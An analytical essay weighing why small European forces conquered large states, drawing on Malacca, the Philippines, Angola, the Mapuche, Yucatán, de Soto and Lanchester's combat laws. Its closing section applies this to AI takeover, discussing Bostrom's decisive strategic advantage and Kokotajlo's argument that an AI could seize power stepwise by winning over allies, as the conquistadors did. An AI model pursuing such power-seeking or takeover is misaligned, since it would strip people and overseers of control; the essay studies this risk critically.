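De Jesus shows in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021) that the Portuguese soon lost their advantage away from their ships. In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed near Broach, in Gujarat, with about 1,800 men. The sultan of Gujarat had around 5,000, with cavalry, field guns and elephants. The sultan's army fell back and the Portuguese followed, until Castro realised that he was being lured away from his boats and hurried back to the river. He was outnumbered by less than three to one, far better odds than Cortés faced at Otumba.

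Castro's enemies had steel, horses and guns, and could get more of them. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that smugglers had supplied the kingdoms around Cochin, in southern India, with more than 130 cannon. The Chinese copied captured Portuguese guns and used them against a Portuguese fleet in 1522. The Mexica, by contrast, sank a captured cannon in the lake because they could not use it.

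In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from Eurasian technology, but not against Asian states. Pizarro's 168 men brought down the Incas, but they think a force that size could never have destroyed the Mughal Empire of India.

Large Asian states could still fall quickly. In April 1526 Babur, a Central Asian prince who ruled Kabul, fought the larger army of the sultan of Delhi at Panipat. His gunners sheltered behind a line of carts while his cavalry rode round the enemy's flanks. The sultan was dead by noon, and Babur founded the Mughal Empire in northern India without the help of an epidemic. But he had about 12,000 men, far more than Albuquerque took to Malacca, and his son lost the throne to an Afghan rival fourteen years later.

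Malacca shows that a small European force could capture a rich city against heavy odds without new diseases, but not how Cortés would have done without smallpox. The Malaccans were better armed than the Mexica, but Albuquerque could sail right up to their city, while Tenochtitlan lay some 200 miles inland. The Portuguese also wanted to control trade and rarely tried to conquer territory, so their failure to win an Asian empire is little evidence of whether they could have won one. De Jesus considers comparisons with Spanish America of little value, partly because the conquistadors were mostly on private expeditions. That judgment is too sweeping, but the objection is a good reason to use the Portuguese case only for narrow questions.

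De Jesus also gives reason to doubt chroniclers' counts of enemy soldiers. In 1504 about 130 Portuguese and the small army of Cochin held off an attack by the ruler of Calicut. Some chroniclers gave the ruler 80,000 men, but de Jesus accepts 5,000 at most. If Cortés exaggerated as much, the 149,000 Tlaxcalans he reported attacking his camp would have numbered about 9,300.

### The Philippines

Spain's conquest in Asia went further than Portugal's, but it began badly. In April 1521 Ferdinand Magellan waded ashore at Mactan, in the Philippines, with about fifty men to punish a chief named Lapulapu. They had steel and armour, but the reefs kept their ships too far out for the guns to help. Lapulapu's warriors attacked the Spaniards' unprotected legs and killed Magellan.

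Miguel López de Legazpi sailed from Mexico in 1564 with fewer than 400 men. He settled on Cebu the next year and took Manila in 1571 with a few hundred Spaniards and a larger number of allies from the central islands. Within a few decades Spain ruled most of the lowlands of the northern and central Philippines. The Muslim sultanates of the south and many peoples in the mountains of Luzon held out for about three centuries.

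The Spaniards won a large territory in the Philippines with a smaller advantage in both weapons and immunity than they had in Mexico. Filipinos had iron weapons, and Manila had cannon. Smallpox was probably not new to Filipinos, because they had long traded with China and the rest of South-East Asia, although their settlements may have been too small to keep it circulating.

The Spaniards could deal with the lowland communities one at a time, which helped them. Most communities had fewer than a hundred households, and many were near the coast, within reach of Spanish ships. No neighbouring empire came to their defence. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* suggests that the galleon trade between Manila and Mexico may explain why Spain gained deeper control in the Philippines than other Europeans had elsewhere in Asia. The trade gave Spaniards a reason to stay, but they had conquered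 much of the lowlands before it was fully established.

### Angola

In Angola, disease worked against the invaders. Paulo Dias de Novais landed at Luanda in 1575 with several hundred soldiers and settlers. He was at first an ally of Ndongo, the main kingdom inland, but war broke out four years later. Malaria and other fevers killed Europeans in large numbers, and horses seldom lived long. The historian John Laband contrasts this vulnerability with Portuguese strength at sea and behind fortifications.

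Steel gave the Portuguese little advantage, because central Africans had made iron weapons for centuries. According to Weapons and Warfare, African soldiers also fought too far apart for slow-firing muskets to do much damage, and an army from the neighbouring kingdom of Kongo had to rescue the Portuguese early in the war. In 1585, according to Balagan's *Armies and Enemies of the Portuguese in Africa*, one of their armies had 130 Portuguese musketeers and 8,000 African archers. Europeans made up about 1.6 per cent of that force, close to Navarrete's estimate of their share of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. But Ndongo and its allies badly defeated the Portuguese in 1589, and the war continued.

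A new governor, Luis Mendes de Vasconcellos, arrived in 1617 with theories of set-piece battle that did not work in Africa, according to Times Higher Education's *MM 2001*, which describes research by the historian John Thornton. The governor recruited the Imbangala, bands of young African fighters, and sacked Ndongo's capital with their help. The royal family escaped and fought on. Hoffman counts Ndongo as a European failure, which it was for most of a century, but the Portuguese captured its last stronghold in 1671.

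The Portuguese war against Ndongo comes closest to testing the disease argument with the immunity reversed, and the result fits Crosby's view that disease mattered more than weapons. But Ndongo's soldiers also had iron, and the Portuguese had almost no cavalry. Because the Portuguese and their African allies lacked all three of the main advantages the Spanish had over the Mexica, their poor results don't show how much each one contributed.

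### The Mapuche of Chile

Chile is a better test of whether steel, horses and epidemics were enough, because the Spaniards had all three there. Pedro de Valdivia, a veteran of Peru, founded Santiago in 1541 with about 150 Spaniards and a larger number of Andean auxiliaries. He then pushed south into the country of the Mapuche, farmers who lived in scattered settlements under many local chiefs. In December 1553 the Mapuche killed him and all the Spaniards in his column at Tucapel. Their war leader Lautaro, who had been Valdivia's groom and knew how horses tired, attacked in successive waves until the cavalry could no longer charge. He beat horsemen who had room to charge, whereas Quizo's men had destroyed similar columns in Peru by trapping them in gorges.

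Epidemics killed many Mapuche in the 1550s and 1560s, but the survivors kept fighting. They massed spearmen against cavalry, and within a few decades they had many horses of their own. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured Túpac Amaru at Vilcabamba 26 years earlier. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost all their towns on the mainland south of the Biobío river. They recognised the river as the frontier in a treaty of 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean republic conquered them in the early 1880s.

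The Mapuche therefore adapted in the way that Hassig thinks the Mexica had no time to. They had time because the Spaniards could not end the war by winning one siege or capturing one leader. When Lautaro died in 1557, other leaders took over. The Incas, who had no steel or horses but could raise far larger armies than Valdivia, had also failed to conquer this country. Distance and poverty protected it as well, since southern Chile had some gold but nothing comparable to Peru's silver.

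### Yucatán and the Itza

The Maya of northern Yucatán were divided among about sixteen independent provinces. Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés in 1519, invaded in 1527 with about 400 men and gave up within two years. He tried again from 1531 until about 1535, when many of his remaining soldiers left after hearing of the gold in Peru. His son led a third attempt from 1540. This time the Xiu, who ruled the province of Maní, joined the Spaniards. The Spaniards founded Mérida in 1542 and put down a large revolt in 1546–47.

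The friar Diego de Landa heard of a pestilence with great pustules that had struck Yucatán before Montejo's invasions. If it was smallpox, Montejo's first two attempts failed even though he had the advantages of disease, steel and horses. He also had trouble keeping his men, because Yucatán had no gold mines. The third attempt succeeded with better local allies, which supports the historians who stress alliances, but by then the Maya had also endured years of war, drought and hunger.

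Farther south, the Itza Maya ruled the forest around Lake Petén Itzá from an island town, Nojpetén. Cortés passed through in 1525 and left a lame horse with them. The Spaniards did not take the town until 13 March 1697, when Martín de Ursúa crossed the lake with about a hundred soldiers in a galley his men had built on the shore and captured the town in a morning.

The gap of 172 years makes the Itza look harder to conquer than they were. For most of that time, the Spaniards sent friars or small parties through the forest, or nobody. When they finally brought a proper warship, they took Nojpetén faster than Cortés had taken Tenochtitlan. This fits Gardiner's argument about ships on lakes, although Nojpetén was far smaller and Ursúa's soldiers had much better guns than Cortés's. Taking the town did not give Ursúa a functioning kingdom to rule, because many of its people fled into the forest.

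### De Soto in North America

Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in May 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. He had over three times as many men as Pizarro took to Cajamarca and at least twelve times as many horses as Cortés landed with. For three years he marched through what is now the south-eastern United States looking for another Peru.

De Soto used Pizarro's method of seizing rulers. He took a chief hostage, demanded food and porters, and released him at the edge of the next territory. This worked repeatedly, but each captive had authority over only one chiefdom, so de Soto had to start again every few weeks. In October 1540 a captive chief named Tascalusa led him into an ambush at the fortified town of Mabila. The Spaniards burned the town and, by their own estimate, killed perhaps 2,500 people. Only about twenty Spaniards died,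 but most of the others were wounded, and the fire destroyed much of their baggage. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about 300 survivors reached Mexico by boat the next year.

Mabila suggests that steel and horses worked about as well in Alabama as in Mexico. But de Soto found no state whose capture would have given him control of a large population. He also found no gold and moved on even when he was winning, so his expedition is a poor measure of whether Spain could have conquered the region if it had wanted to stay.

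The role of disease in Hernando de Soto's expedition is uncertain. His men saw empty towns in what is now South Carolina and heard that a pestilence had struck two years earlier, but nobody knows whether it came from Europe. Many of the worst epidemics in the region came after the expedition had left. The expedition is therefore better evidence about equipment and hostage-taking than about disease.

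### The Black Death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the population within about five years, a death rate at least as high as McCaa's estimate for Mexico in 1520. Alfonso XI of Castile died of plague in 1350 while besieging Gibraltar, and his sons Peter and Henry later fought a civil war for the throne, as Huayna Capac's sons did in Peru. Yet no small outside force overthrew Castile, and England and France were soon at war with each other again.

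The Black Death shows that states can survive enormous losses when nobody is in a position to exploit them. But Europe's neighbours also caught the plague and no invader had an immune army, so the Black Death cannot show what happens when an epidemic spares one side, as smallpox largely spared the Spaniards.

The Ottoman Turks did gain ground in Europe at this time. They had entered as allies of one side in a Byzantine civil war, and in 1354 they occupied Gallipoli after an earthquake damaged its walls. This looks rather like Cortés's use of local divisions, but the Ottomans were a neighbouring state with a large army and could keep sending more troops across a narrow strait.

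### Was there a state to seize?

The American cases suggest that empires fell faster than peoples without a central government. Hoffman notes that Europeans had much more trouble with less hierarchical groups, such as the nomads of the North American plains, who adopted horses and guns and fought on into the nineteenth century. In Mexico and Peru, a few Europeans could replace the old rulers and live off the tribute and labour that people already owed.

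| Place | Political organisation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | Empire of tribute-paying cities | About two years |
| Peru | Centralised empire | One year from Cajamarca to Cuzco, forty to Vilcabamba |
| Malacca | Sultanate with a rich port | Weeks for the port; the sultan fought on elsewhere |
| Philippine lowlands | Many small communities | A few decades from 1565 |
| Ndongo, Angola | Kingdom | 96 years from the Portuguese landing |
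| Northern Yucatán | About sixteen provinces | Twenty years |
| Southern Chile | Scattered settlements under local chiefs | More than three centuries |
| South-eastern North America | Separate chiefdoms | De Soto's men left after four years |

Ndongo and the Philippine lowlands do not fit this pattern. Ndongo had a king and a capital but held out for almost a century, while the lowlands had no central government and fell fairly quickly. Ndongo's rulers avoided capture even after they lost their capital, as did Mahmud Shah after Malacca and Manco after Cuzco. A central state helps an invader only if he can capture its ruler, or win over so many of the ruler's subjects that he doesn't need to.

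Geography seems to have helped the Spanish conquer the Philippines even though there was no state to take over. Ships could reach most of the lowland towns, and each was too small to resist for long. The Mapuche were just as divided, but they could retreat inland and had enough people to gather large armies. Political organisation therefore helps predict how long a conquest would take, but doesn't fully explain it.

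### Sharman and Hoffman on European superiority

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. In Asia and Africa, they survived by deferring to strong rulers, and they dominated the sea largely because those rulers cared more about land. He attributes much of their success in the Americas to disease, and his article *Myths of military revolution* also stresses local allies. Sharman mainly argues against the "military revolution" theory, which holds that constant war in Europe produced new weapons, drilled armies and stronger states, which then conquered the world. He points out that the expeditions overseas were nothing like those armies. Cortés, for example, led a private force with few guns.

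The Portuguese retreat at Broach and the long war in Angola support Sharman. His account of the Americas is weaker. Abián Cubillo (2022) argues in *Una visión global sobre la Revolución Militar* that Sharman plays down technology by saying steel mattered more than gunpowder there. But steel was itself a technological advantage, because the peoples of the Americas had none. Sharman also cites the Mapuche, who still used bows in the early nineteenth century and had no central state, as proof that a people could resist without copying Europe. Abián Cubillo replies that keeping the bow did not stop them from using other weapons. Sharman himself says horses and firearms were central to their survival.

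Hoffman takes nearly the opposite view. He cites an estimate that Europeans already controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, before industry could have helped them much, and he credits what he calls the gunpowder technology. He argues that disease cannot be the whole answer because Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity in the Americas. He attributes Europe's lead to a "tournament", a contest in which rivals make huge efforts to win a prize. European rulers fought constantly for territory, glory and religion, and could raise enormous sums to do it. Gunpowder weapons were new and could still be improved a great deal, so their users learned something from each war. Other regions also had frequent wars, but lacked this combination of money, incentives and focus on gunpowder.

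Hoffman defines the technology very broadly, to include swords, armour, lances, training, supply, organisation and everything else that made victory more likely. He defends this by comparing it to computers, which one can't understand from the hardware alone. But the breadth of the definition makes his theory hard to test, since almost any victory against the odds counts as evidence for the technology.

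The tournament explanation also combines two different kinds of advantage. Steel swords and cavalry were old, and much of Eurasia had them. Hoffman mentions that Europeans thought Japanese blades better than their own. Guilmartin, quoted by de Jesus, thought that the Spanish "could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder". If so, the tournament explains the later conquests in India and Africa better than it explains Peru. The Italian Wars did give Spain experienced infantry, but an Ottoman or Mughal force that reached Cajamarca would also have had steel, horses and immunity. Spain differed from those empires in having ships that could cross the Atlantic and the will to send them.

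### Limits of the comparison

These campaigns differ in weapons, immunity, allies, terrain, government, distance from the sea and the invaders' aims, and these factors often vary together. There are more differences than campaigns, and no one has found a case that matches Mexico in everything except smallpox, or Peru in everything except steel. Comparing the campaigns can disprove simple claims, such as that mass death alone brings conquest or that horses always beat men on foot, but it cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

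The campaigns also influenced one another. De Soto had learned from Pizarro, and Montejo from Cortés. That experience should have helped them, so their failures suggest that Florida and Yucatán were harder to conquer, not merely that their commanders were worse. The defenders learned too, as Lautaro did in Valdivia's stables. A tactic that depends on surprise, like the seizure at Cajamarca, may work best the first time a people faces it.

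Successful expeditions also attract far more attention than failures, which creates a selection effect. Sharman, quoted in Asian Review of Books, complains of "a tendency to string together Western victories" into a story of four centuries of dominance. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo likewise groups Albuquerque with Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for takeover by a small force. History News Network's *Guns, Empires and Indians* warns that using "guns, germs and steel" as a blanket formula can erase the Native peoples whose history does not fit it.

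The later expeditions of two men involved in the conquest of Mexico show how much this selection can leave out. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the judge who reported the smallpox outbreak to Charles V, took about 600 colonists to the Atlantic coast of North America in 1526. He died there within months, and only about 150 of the colonists returned. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten at Cempoala, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with some 300 men and 40 horses. Cortés had about as many Spaniards when he first fought Tlaxcala, but only about a third as many horses. Four members of Narváez's expedition reached Mexico eight years later.

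Selection can also make the Spaniards look weaker than they were. Some failures are famous because they were spectacular, while many small, successful conquests in Central America and the Caribbean get little attention. The Spaniards also sent their best-equipped expeditions towards rumours of gold and large cities, so they met empires more often than chance would predict, and a count of their victories would partly measure how well they chose their targets.

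## How to weigh causes that acted together

Even a much better set of campaigns to compare would not settle how to divide the credit, because the advantages affected one another. Two historians who name many of the same causes draw opposite conclusions from them. Restall thinks success very probably required disease, native disunity and steel together. In ACOUP's *Collections*, a series of essays on the history behind a strategy game, the military historian Bret Devereaux calls the outcome "wildly overdetermined", meaning that fewer causes than were present would have been enough. He lists germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined close formations, and thinks any one of them would have given almost any Old World farming society a military advantage likely to prove overwhelming.

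### One expedition or eventual conquest

The two claims are partly about different things, since Restall is explaining why particular expeditions succeeded and Devereaux is explaining why the Old World conquered the New. In the passage that Far Outliers reprinted, Restall uses Inga Clendinnen's description of the Mexican war as "a close-run thing" and adds that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Devereaux argues that the first society in Europe, Asia or Africa to get an army across the ocean was very likely to win, and that a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages about fifteen centuries earlier.

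A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be right. If a single expedition has a one in five chance of overthrowing an empire, most expeditions will fail, but ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If losing one advantage cuts the chance to one in twenty, any given expedition is almost certain to fail, as Restall says. But forty independent attempts would still have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success, so losing the advantage would delay the conquest more than prevent it.

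In reality, commanders learned from earlier expeditions, so the outcomes were not independent. Each attempt also needed funding, and investors might have given up long before the fortieth. Still, Spain could survive many failed expeditions, and only one had to succeed for the Aztec empire to fall.

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show that a cause's importance depends on what is being explained. The particular cell of attackers matters a great deal to explaining why the attacks came in 2001 and not 2002, but little to explaining why they came in 2001 and not after 2020, because the network behind the cell would probably have found another. Likewise, Maxixcatzin's support for Cortés in July 1520 may be essential to explaining why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, but it matters much less to explaining why Europeans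 ruled Mexico by 1700.

Some disagreement remains, and Devereaux's claim is the more vulnerable of the two. Any Old World army needed ships to reach the Americas, whatever its other advantages. The legion in his comparison would have brought iron, horses and discipline together, along with about 5,000 men, some thirty times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. The comparison therefore supports his point that old technologies were enough, but not that any one of them was enough alone. The Mapuche also held out for centuries against an enemy that had nearly everything on his list.

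### Four advantages that multiply

A made-up case makes the difference between the two views easier to see. Two expeditions each start with a fighting power of 1 and can have four advantages: steel, horses, immunity to smallpox and local allies. Each advantage multiplies the first expedition's power by 3 but adds 2 to the second's. One advantage takes either expedition from 1 to 3, but all four take the first to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and the second to 9 (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2).

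| Advantages present | Power if they multiply | Power if they add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 9 | 5 |
| Three | 27 | 7 |
| Four | 81 | 9 |

Whether the first expedition needs all its advantages depends on the strength of the enemy. If victory takes a power of 50, losing any one advantage leaves the expedition with 27, and the campaign fails. Each advantage is then necessary but not sufficient by itself, which is close to Restall's view.

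Suppose an expedition could lose any one of its advantages and still win, but could not lose two. No single advantage would then be necessary, but each could still matter. Showing that Cortés could have won without smallpox would therefore not prove that smallpox was unimportant, because without it he might have been unable to win if he had also lacked horses.

If victory takes only 2.5, each advantage is enough alone, which is Devereaux's view in its strongest form. The advantages multiply as before, and only the difficulty of the task has changed. Compounding and overdetermination are therefore compatible, because advantages can reinforce one another and together far exceed what the war required.

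Advantages that add can also be necessary. If the second expedition needs a power of 8, it too fails when it loses any one of its four advantages. But this happens only if the required power is between 7 and 9, whereas for the first expedition it can be between 27 and 81. Losing one advantage removes two thirds of the first expedition's power and less than a quarter of the second's. Restall's claim is much easier to believe if steel, disease and disunity multiplied one another's effects than if their effects merely added up.

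### Why percentages of credit have no fixed meaning

If advantages add, steel's share of the victory is clear. In the second expedition, each advantage supplies 2 of the 8 points gained, or 25 per cent, whatever order they arrive in.

In the first expedition, steel's share of the gain depends on the order in which the causes are added. If steel comes first, it raises power from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 80 points gained, or 2.5 per cent. If it comes last, it raises power from 27 to 81, which is 54 points, or 67.5 per cent.

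One solution is to average each advantage's contribution over every possible order of adding them, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Another is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Both methods give four equal advantages 25 per cent of the credit each, but they can disagree when the advantages are unequal. Suppose horses double an army's power and allies multiply it by ten. Averaging over the two orders gives the horses 29 per cent of the credit, while logarithms give them 23 per cent. Both methods are reasonable, and no fact about the war makes either one correct.

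The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this problem in 1974, when scientists were arguing about how much of human intelligence was due to genes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), he argued that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of a single event each one caused. When two bricklayers build a wall side by side, counting each man's bricks shows how much of it he built. But when one man only makes the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick says nothing about who built how much.

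Scientists often try to avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation within a group each cause explains. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the group, and the same is true of the conquests. All the Spanish expeditions in the Americas carried steel, so differences in steel cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed, even if all of them would have failed without it. Their local allies differed a great deal, so alliances will seem to explain much more. If the comparison also includes the Portuguese in Angola, whose opponents had iron weapons, steel will look more important. A historian who compares only conquistadors may therefore undervalue what they all had in common.

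The philosopher Elliott Sober examined how to weigh joint causes in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988). A physicist can say how much of a particle's acceleration comes from gravity and how much from an electrical force, because each force would produce its part without the other, and the parts add up. Nobody can divide a maize plant's height between its genes and its fertiliser in that way, because a plant without genes would have no height. But a farmer can still find out how much taller the plant grows with more fertiliser.

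### Measuring the difference a cause made

Northcott builds his method on that kind of comparison. He defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level without it, while everything else stays the same. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the level is its probability.

Northcott's example is the Nazi rise to power. Suppose, for illustration, that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together made a Nazi government 80 per cent likely. Without unemployment the chance would have been 10 per cent, without Hitler's charisma 20 per cent, and without anti-Semitism 30 per cent. The strength of each cause is the drop in probability when it alone is removed, which gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 1.8, more than the total probability of 0.8, because each drop is measured with the other two causes still present. Northcott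 can therefore rank causes that interact while accepting Lewontin's point that they cannot be split into portions.

Surprisingly, his measure gives each cause of an overdetermined event little or no strength. When the invented expedition needs a power of 50, each of its four advantages has a strength of 1, because removing any of them turns certain victory into certain defeat. When it needs only 2.5, each has a strength of 0, because the other three would have won anyway. If Devereaux is right about the conquests, steel, horses and germs each made little difference to the final outcome because the others were powerful enough to win without it.

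Northcott also shows that a small contribution can matter as much as a large one. At the battle of Waterloo, the British fought Napoleon for most of the day and the Prussians arrived late. If neither could have won alone, each made the same difference to the result, however many soldiers they brought. Navarrete estimates that Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. That figure is good evidence of who did the fighting and dying, but it does not show that the Spaniards mattered a hundredth as much as their allies to the city's fall.

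A necessary cause can also be less important than an unnecessary one. Cortés had to leave Cuba to conquer Mexico, but leaving may have raised his chance of success only from zero to, say, 10 per cent. Another cause might have raised it from 10 per cent to 90 without being strictly necessary, and on Northcott's measure that cause would have been eight times as strong.

Historians who use this measure need to specify the alternative they are comparing events with, but they often leave it vague. "Without allies" could mean that Tlaxcala stayed neutral or that it joined the Mexica, which would have been far worse for Cortés. "Without smallpox" could mean that the disease never reached Mexico or that it arrived a year later. Two historians who seem to disagree about how much smallpox mattered may have different alternatives in mind.

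### Lanchester's laws and odds of 50 to 1

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out to what extent better soldiers can make up for smaller numbers. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), he contrasts hand-to-hand fighting with fighting at long range.

In hand-to-hand fighting, roughly equal numbers are in action at any moment as long as the line holds, because each man can fight only the man in front of him. An army's strength is then its numbers multiplied by the fighting value of each soldier, a relationship called the linear law. If 400 soldiers face 20,000, the fight is even only if each of the 400 kills 50 opponents, on average, before he dies. If the battle is a series of duels, he has to win about 98 per cent of them.

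With long-range weapons, everyone can shoot at once and several people can shoot at the same target. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes this as two equations, in which R and G are the sizes of the red and green armies, and r and g are the fighting values of their soldiers:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

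Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so if both sides fight to the end, the one with the larger term wins. This is called the square law because an army's strength now depends on the square of its numbers. At odds of 50 to 1, each soldier in the smaller army must be 50 × 50, or 2,500, times as effective as an opponent. He has 50 times as many enemies to kill, and because 50 times as many are shooting at him, he has a fiftieth of the time to do it.

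The difference between 50 and 2,500 explains much of how so few could survive against so many. A close formation helps keep a battle near the lower figure. Suppose the 400 stand three feet apart in a square with twenty men on each side. The square is about 240 feet around. If the attackers need six feet each to swing their weapons, as Hassig believes Mexica warriors did, only about forty of the 20,000 can strike at any moment, plus a few at the corners. The attackers can replace their losses, but the men in the square can also take turns at the edge.

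A commander can get a similar result by fighting the enemy in parts. If the 20,000 arrive in fifty separate groups of 400, the requirement under the square law falls from 2,500 to 50, the same as in hand-to-hand fighting. Many of Cortés's attacks on the towns around the lake let him fight the empire's forces a few at a time.

Stones, arrows and darts increase the fighting advantage a smaller force needs, because men at the rear can use them too. Lanchester noted that bows and crossbows shared some of the properties of firearms. Armour is therefore more valuable in battle than it would be in a duel. It made most missiles less deadly, so the Spaniards' enemies had to come close to kill them, and at close range they faced steel swords only a few at a time. Armour and steel swords probably multiplied each other's effects.

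Narrow ground should also help a small army. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this with simulated battles in a game and with real ants. In both, small armies of strong fighters did better against large armies of weak ones on complex ground. Lymbery explains in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that large armies find it harder to surround their opponents in tunnels, alleyways and difficult terrain.

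The Spaniards did best on open plains and worst on causeways and in gorges, because the outcome depended on how many attackers could reach each defender. Many attackers could reach them on a causeway with canoes on both sides, or in a gorge with men on the heights above.

Real armies also rarely fight to the last man. Suppose the 20,000 run after losing a tenth of their number, while the 400, with nowhere to run, fight until half of them are dead. Under the linear law, each of the 400 needs to be only 10 times as effective as an opponent. Under the square law, the figure is still about 630. A small army that can frighten its enemy into running, or kill the leaders who hold it together, therefore needs far less of an advantage than it would in a fight to the last man.

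Lanchester's laws can also help weigh the contribution of allies. With their support, the attackers seldom fought at odds of 50 to 1 after 1519. MacKay calculates a mixed army's strength under the square law by multiplying the square of its total number by its average fighting value. Suppose 1,000 Spaniards, each worth ten ordinary soldiers, join 99,000 allies. They raise the army's strength by only about 11 per cent. But if their charges open gaps that make each ally 50 per cent more effective, the gain is about 62 per cent, most of which comes from the allies fighting better.

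These calculations help in thinking about a battle but are poor at predicting one. Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared four versions of the laws with the casualties in more than a thousand land battles between 1620 and 1905. Both of Lanchester's original laws fitted badly. The best fit came from a version in which losses depend on an army's own size and both armies tire as the battle goes on. Tiredness would be especially dangerous for a small force surrounded by fresh opponents. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) likewise finds that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to the winner in two sets of historical battles. It cites the analyst Daniel Willard, who explained that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, which may follow different laws. At Tenochtitlan,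 for example, swordsmen fought hand to hand on a causeway while canoemen shot at them from the water.

Rubio-Campillo's results also suggest how unusual an advantage of 50 would be. In the best-fitting model, for the battles of 1620 to 1701, a soldier on the side that lost the smaller share of its men was worth about 2.4 opponents on average. Those battles don't measure the advantage of steel over obsidian, which was surely larger. But an army outnumbered 50 to 1 would have needed an advantage about twenty times as large to win a straight fight, even under the linear law.

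### What evidence would decide between the explanations

Testing whether an advantage was necessary requires a similar campaign without it, and testing whether it was sufficient requires one in which the invaders had little else. Neither is available for steel in Mexico, and campaigns elsewhere differ in too many ways to serve as comparisons.

Records of who won are not enough to tell whether advantages added or multiplied. In the invented example, removing one advantage can turn victory into defeat in either case. More detailed measures would help, such as casualties, the distance an army advanced in a day or the time a town took to fall. If horsemen extend an army's daily advance by a hundred yards whether or not allied labourers have cleared the way, the two advantages add. If they extend it by almost nothing without the labourers and by half a mile with them, the advantages multiply.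 The siege of Tenochtitlan looks much more like the second case, since the horsemen depended on the labourers and the infantry depended on the brigantines.

How close the Spaniards came to defeat is the best evidence on overdetermination. If they had far more power than they needed, they should have won comfortably even when one advantage failed, whereas if they needed every advantage, they should often have come close to disaster. Their narrow escapes in September 1519 and July 1520 support Restall's view, at least for this expedition. But survivors who wanted rewards had reason to exaggerate their danger, and one commander's narrow escape does not show that the next fleet would have failed.

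The margin also changed during the war, so smallpox may have been necessary to Cortés's survival in late 1520 but no longer essential by the following June. To test this, historians would need to know how many Mexica warriors were fit to fight in autumn 1520 and what their rulers meant to do with them. A reliable account that the Mexica called off a planned attack on Tlaxcala because of the epidemic would greatly strengthen Restall's claim about disease. Smallpox would look much less important if they had never intended to leave the valley.

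## What the conquests can support in arguments about AI dominance

Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the conquests as evidence that a small actor with a few advantages can take power from a much larger one. They usually ask what it would take to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". The actor gaining it could be an AI system pursuing its own goals, or a government or company that controls one.

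*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader in AI could use it to keep rivals behind indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI began to improve very fast.

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and neither did Spain, which never ruled the whole world. Their conquests are relevant to the narrower question of how strong an actor must be before it can start taking over.

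### Does a conqueror need to be stronger than everyone else?

The best-known version of the argument is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, was answering a claim he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. As he summarised it, nobody can take over the world without having more power than the rest of the world combined, so an AI would have to start out with the resources of a great power or outgrow everyone else. He later called one form of this claim "the China Argument", which holds that an AI merely more capable than any person could not take over the world, because China is far more capable than any person and still cannot.

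In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo offered a different model, describing military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. A conqueror beats or wins over one rival, adds that rival's forces to his own, and moves on to the next, so he never has to be stronger than all his opponents at once. This fits Mexico well. Cortés landed with about 500 men, and two years later he was besieging Tenochtitlan with tens of thousands of allies.

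Kokotajlo thought the mistake led people to underestimate the danger from AI. His example was a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI taking over the world at only 40 per cent, even after it had escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

### Kokotajlo's argument from three conquests

Kokotajlo's starting point is that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Malacca and other ports for Portugal, all came from the same small part of Europe and won against great odds within about thirty years. He thinks this is too much of a coincidence to explain by luck or individual genius. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted that he would find a third conqueror like them, and he discovered Albuquerque the same morning.

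The prediction was correct, but he was looking for a success. If he had looked for failures, he could have found Ayllón and Narváez just as easily. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around, found little and starved. In a comment on his essay, he estimated one or two failures for every success and pointed out that the two largest American empires had both fallen.

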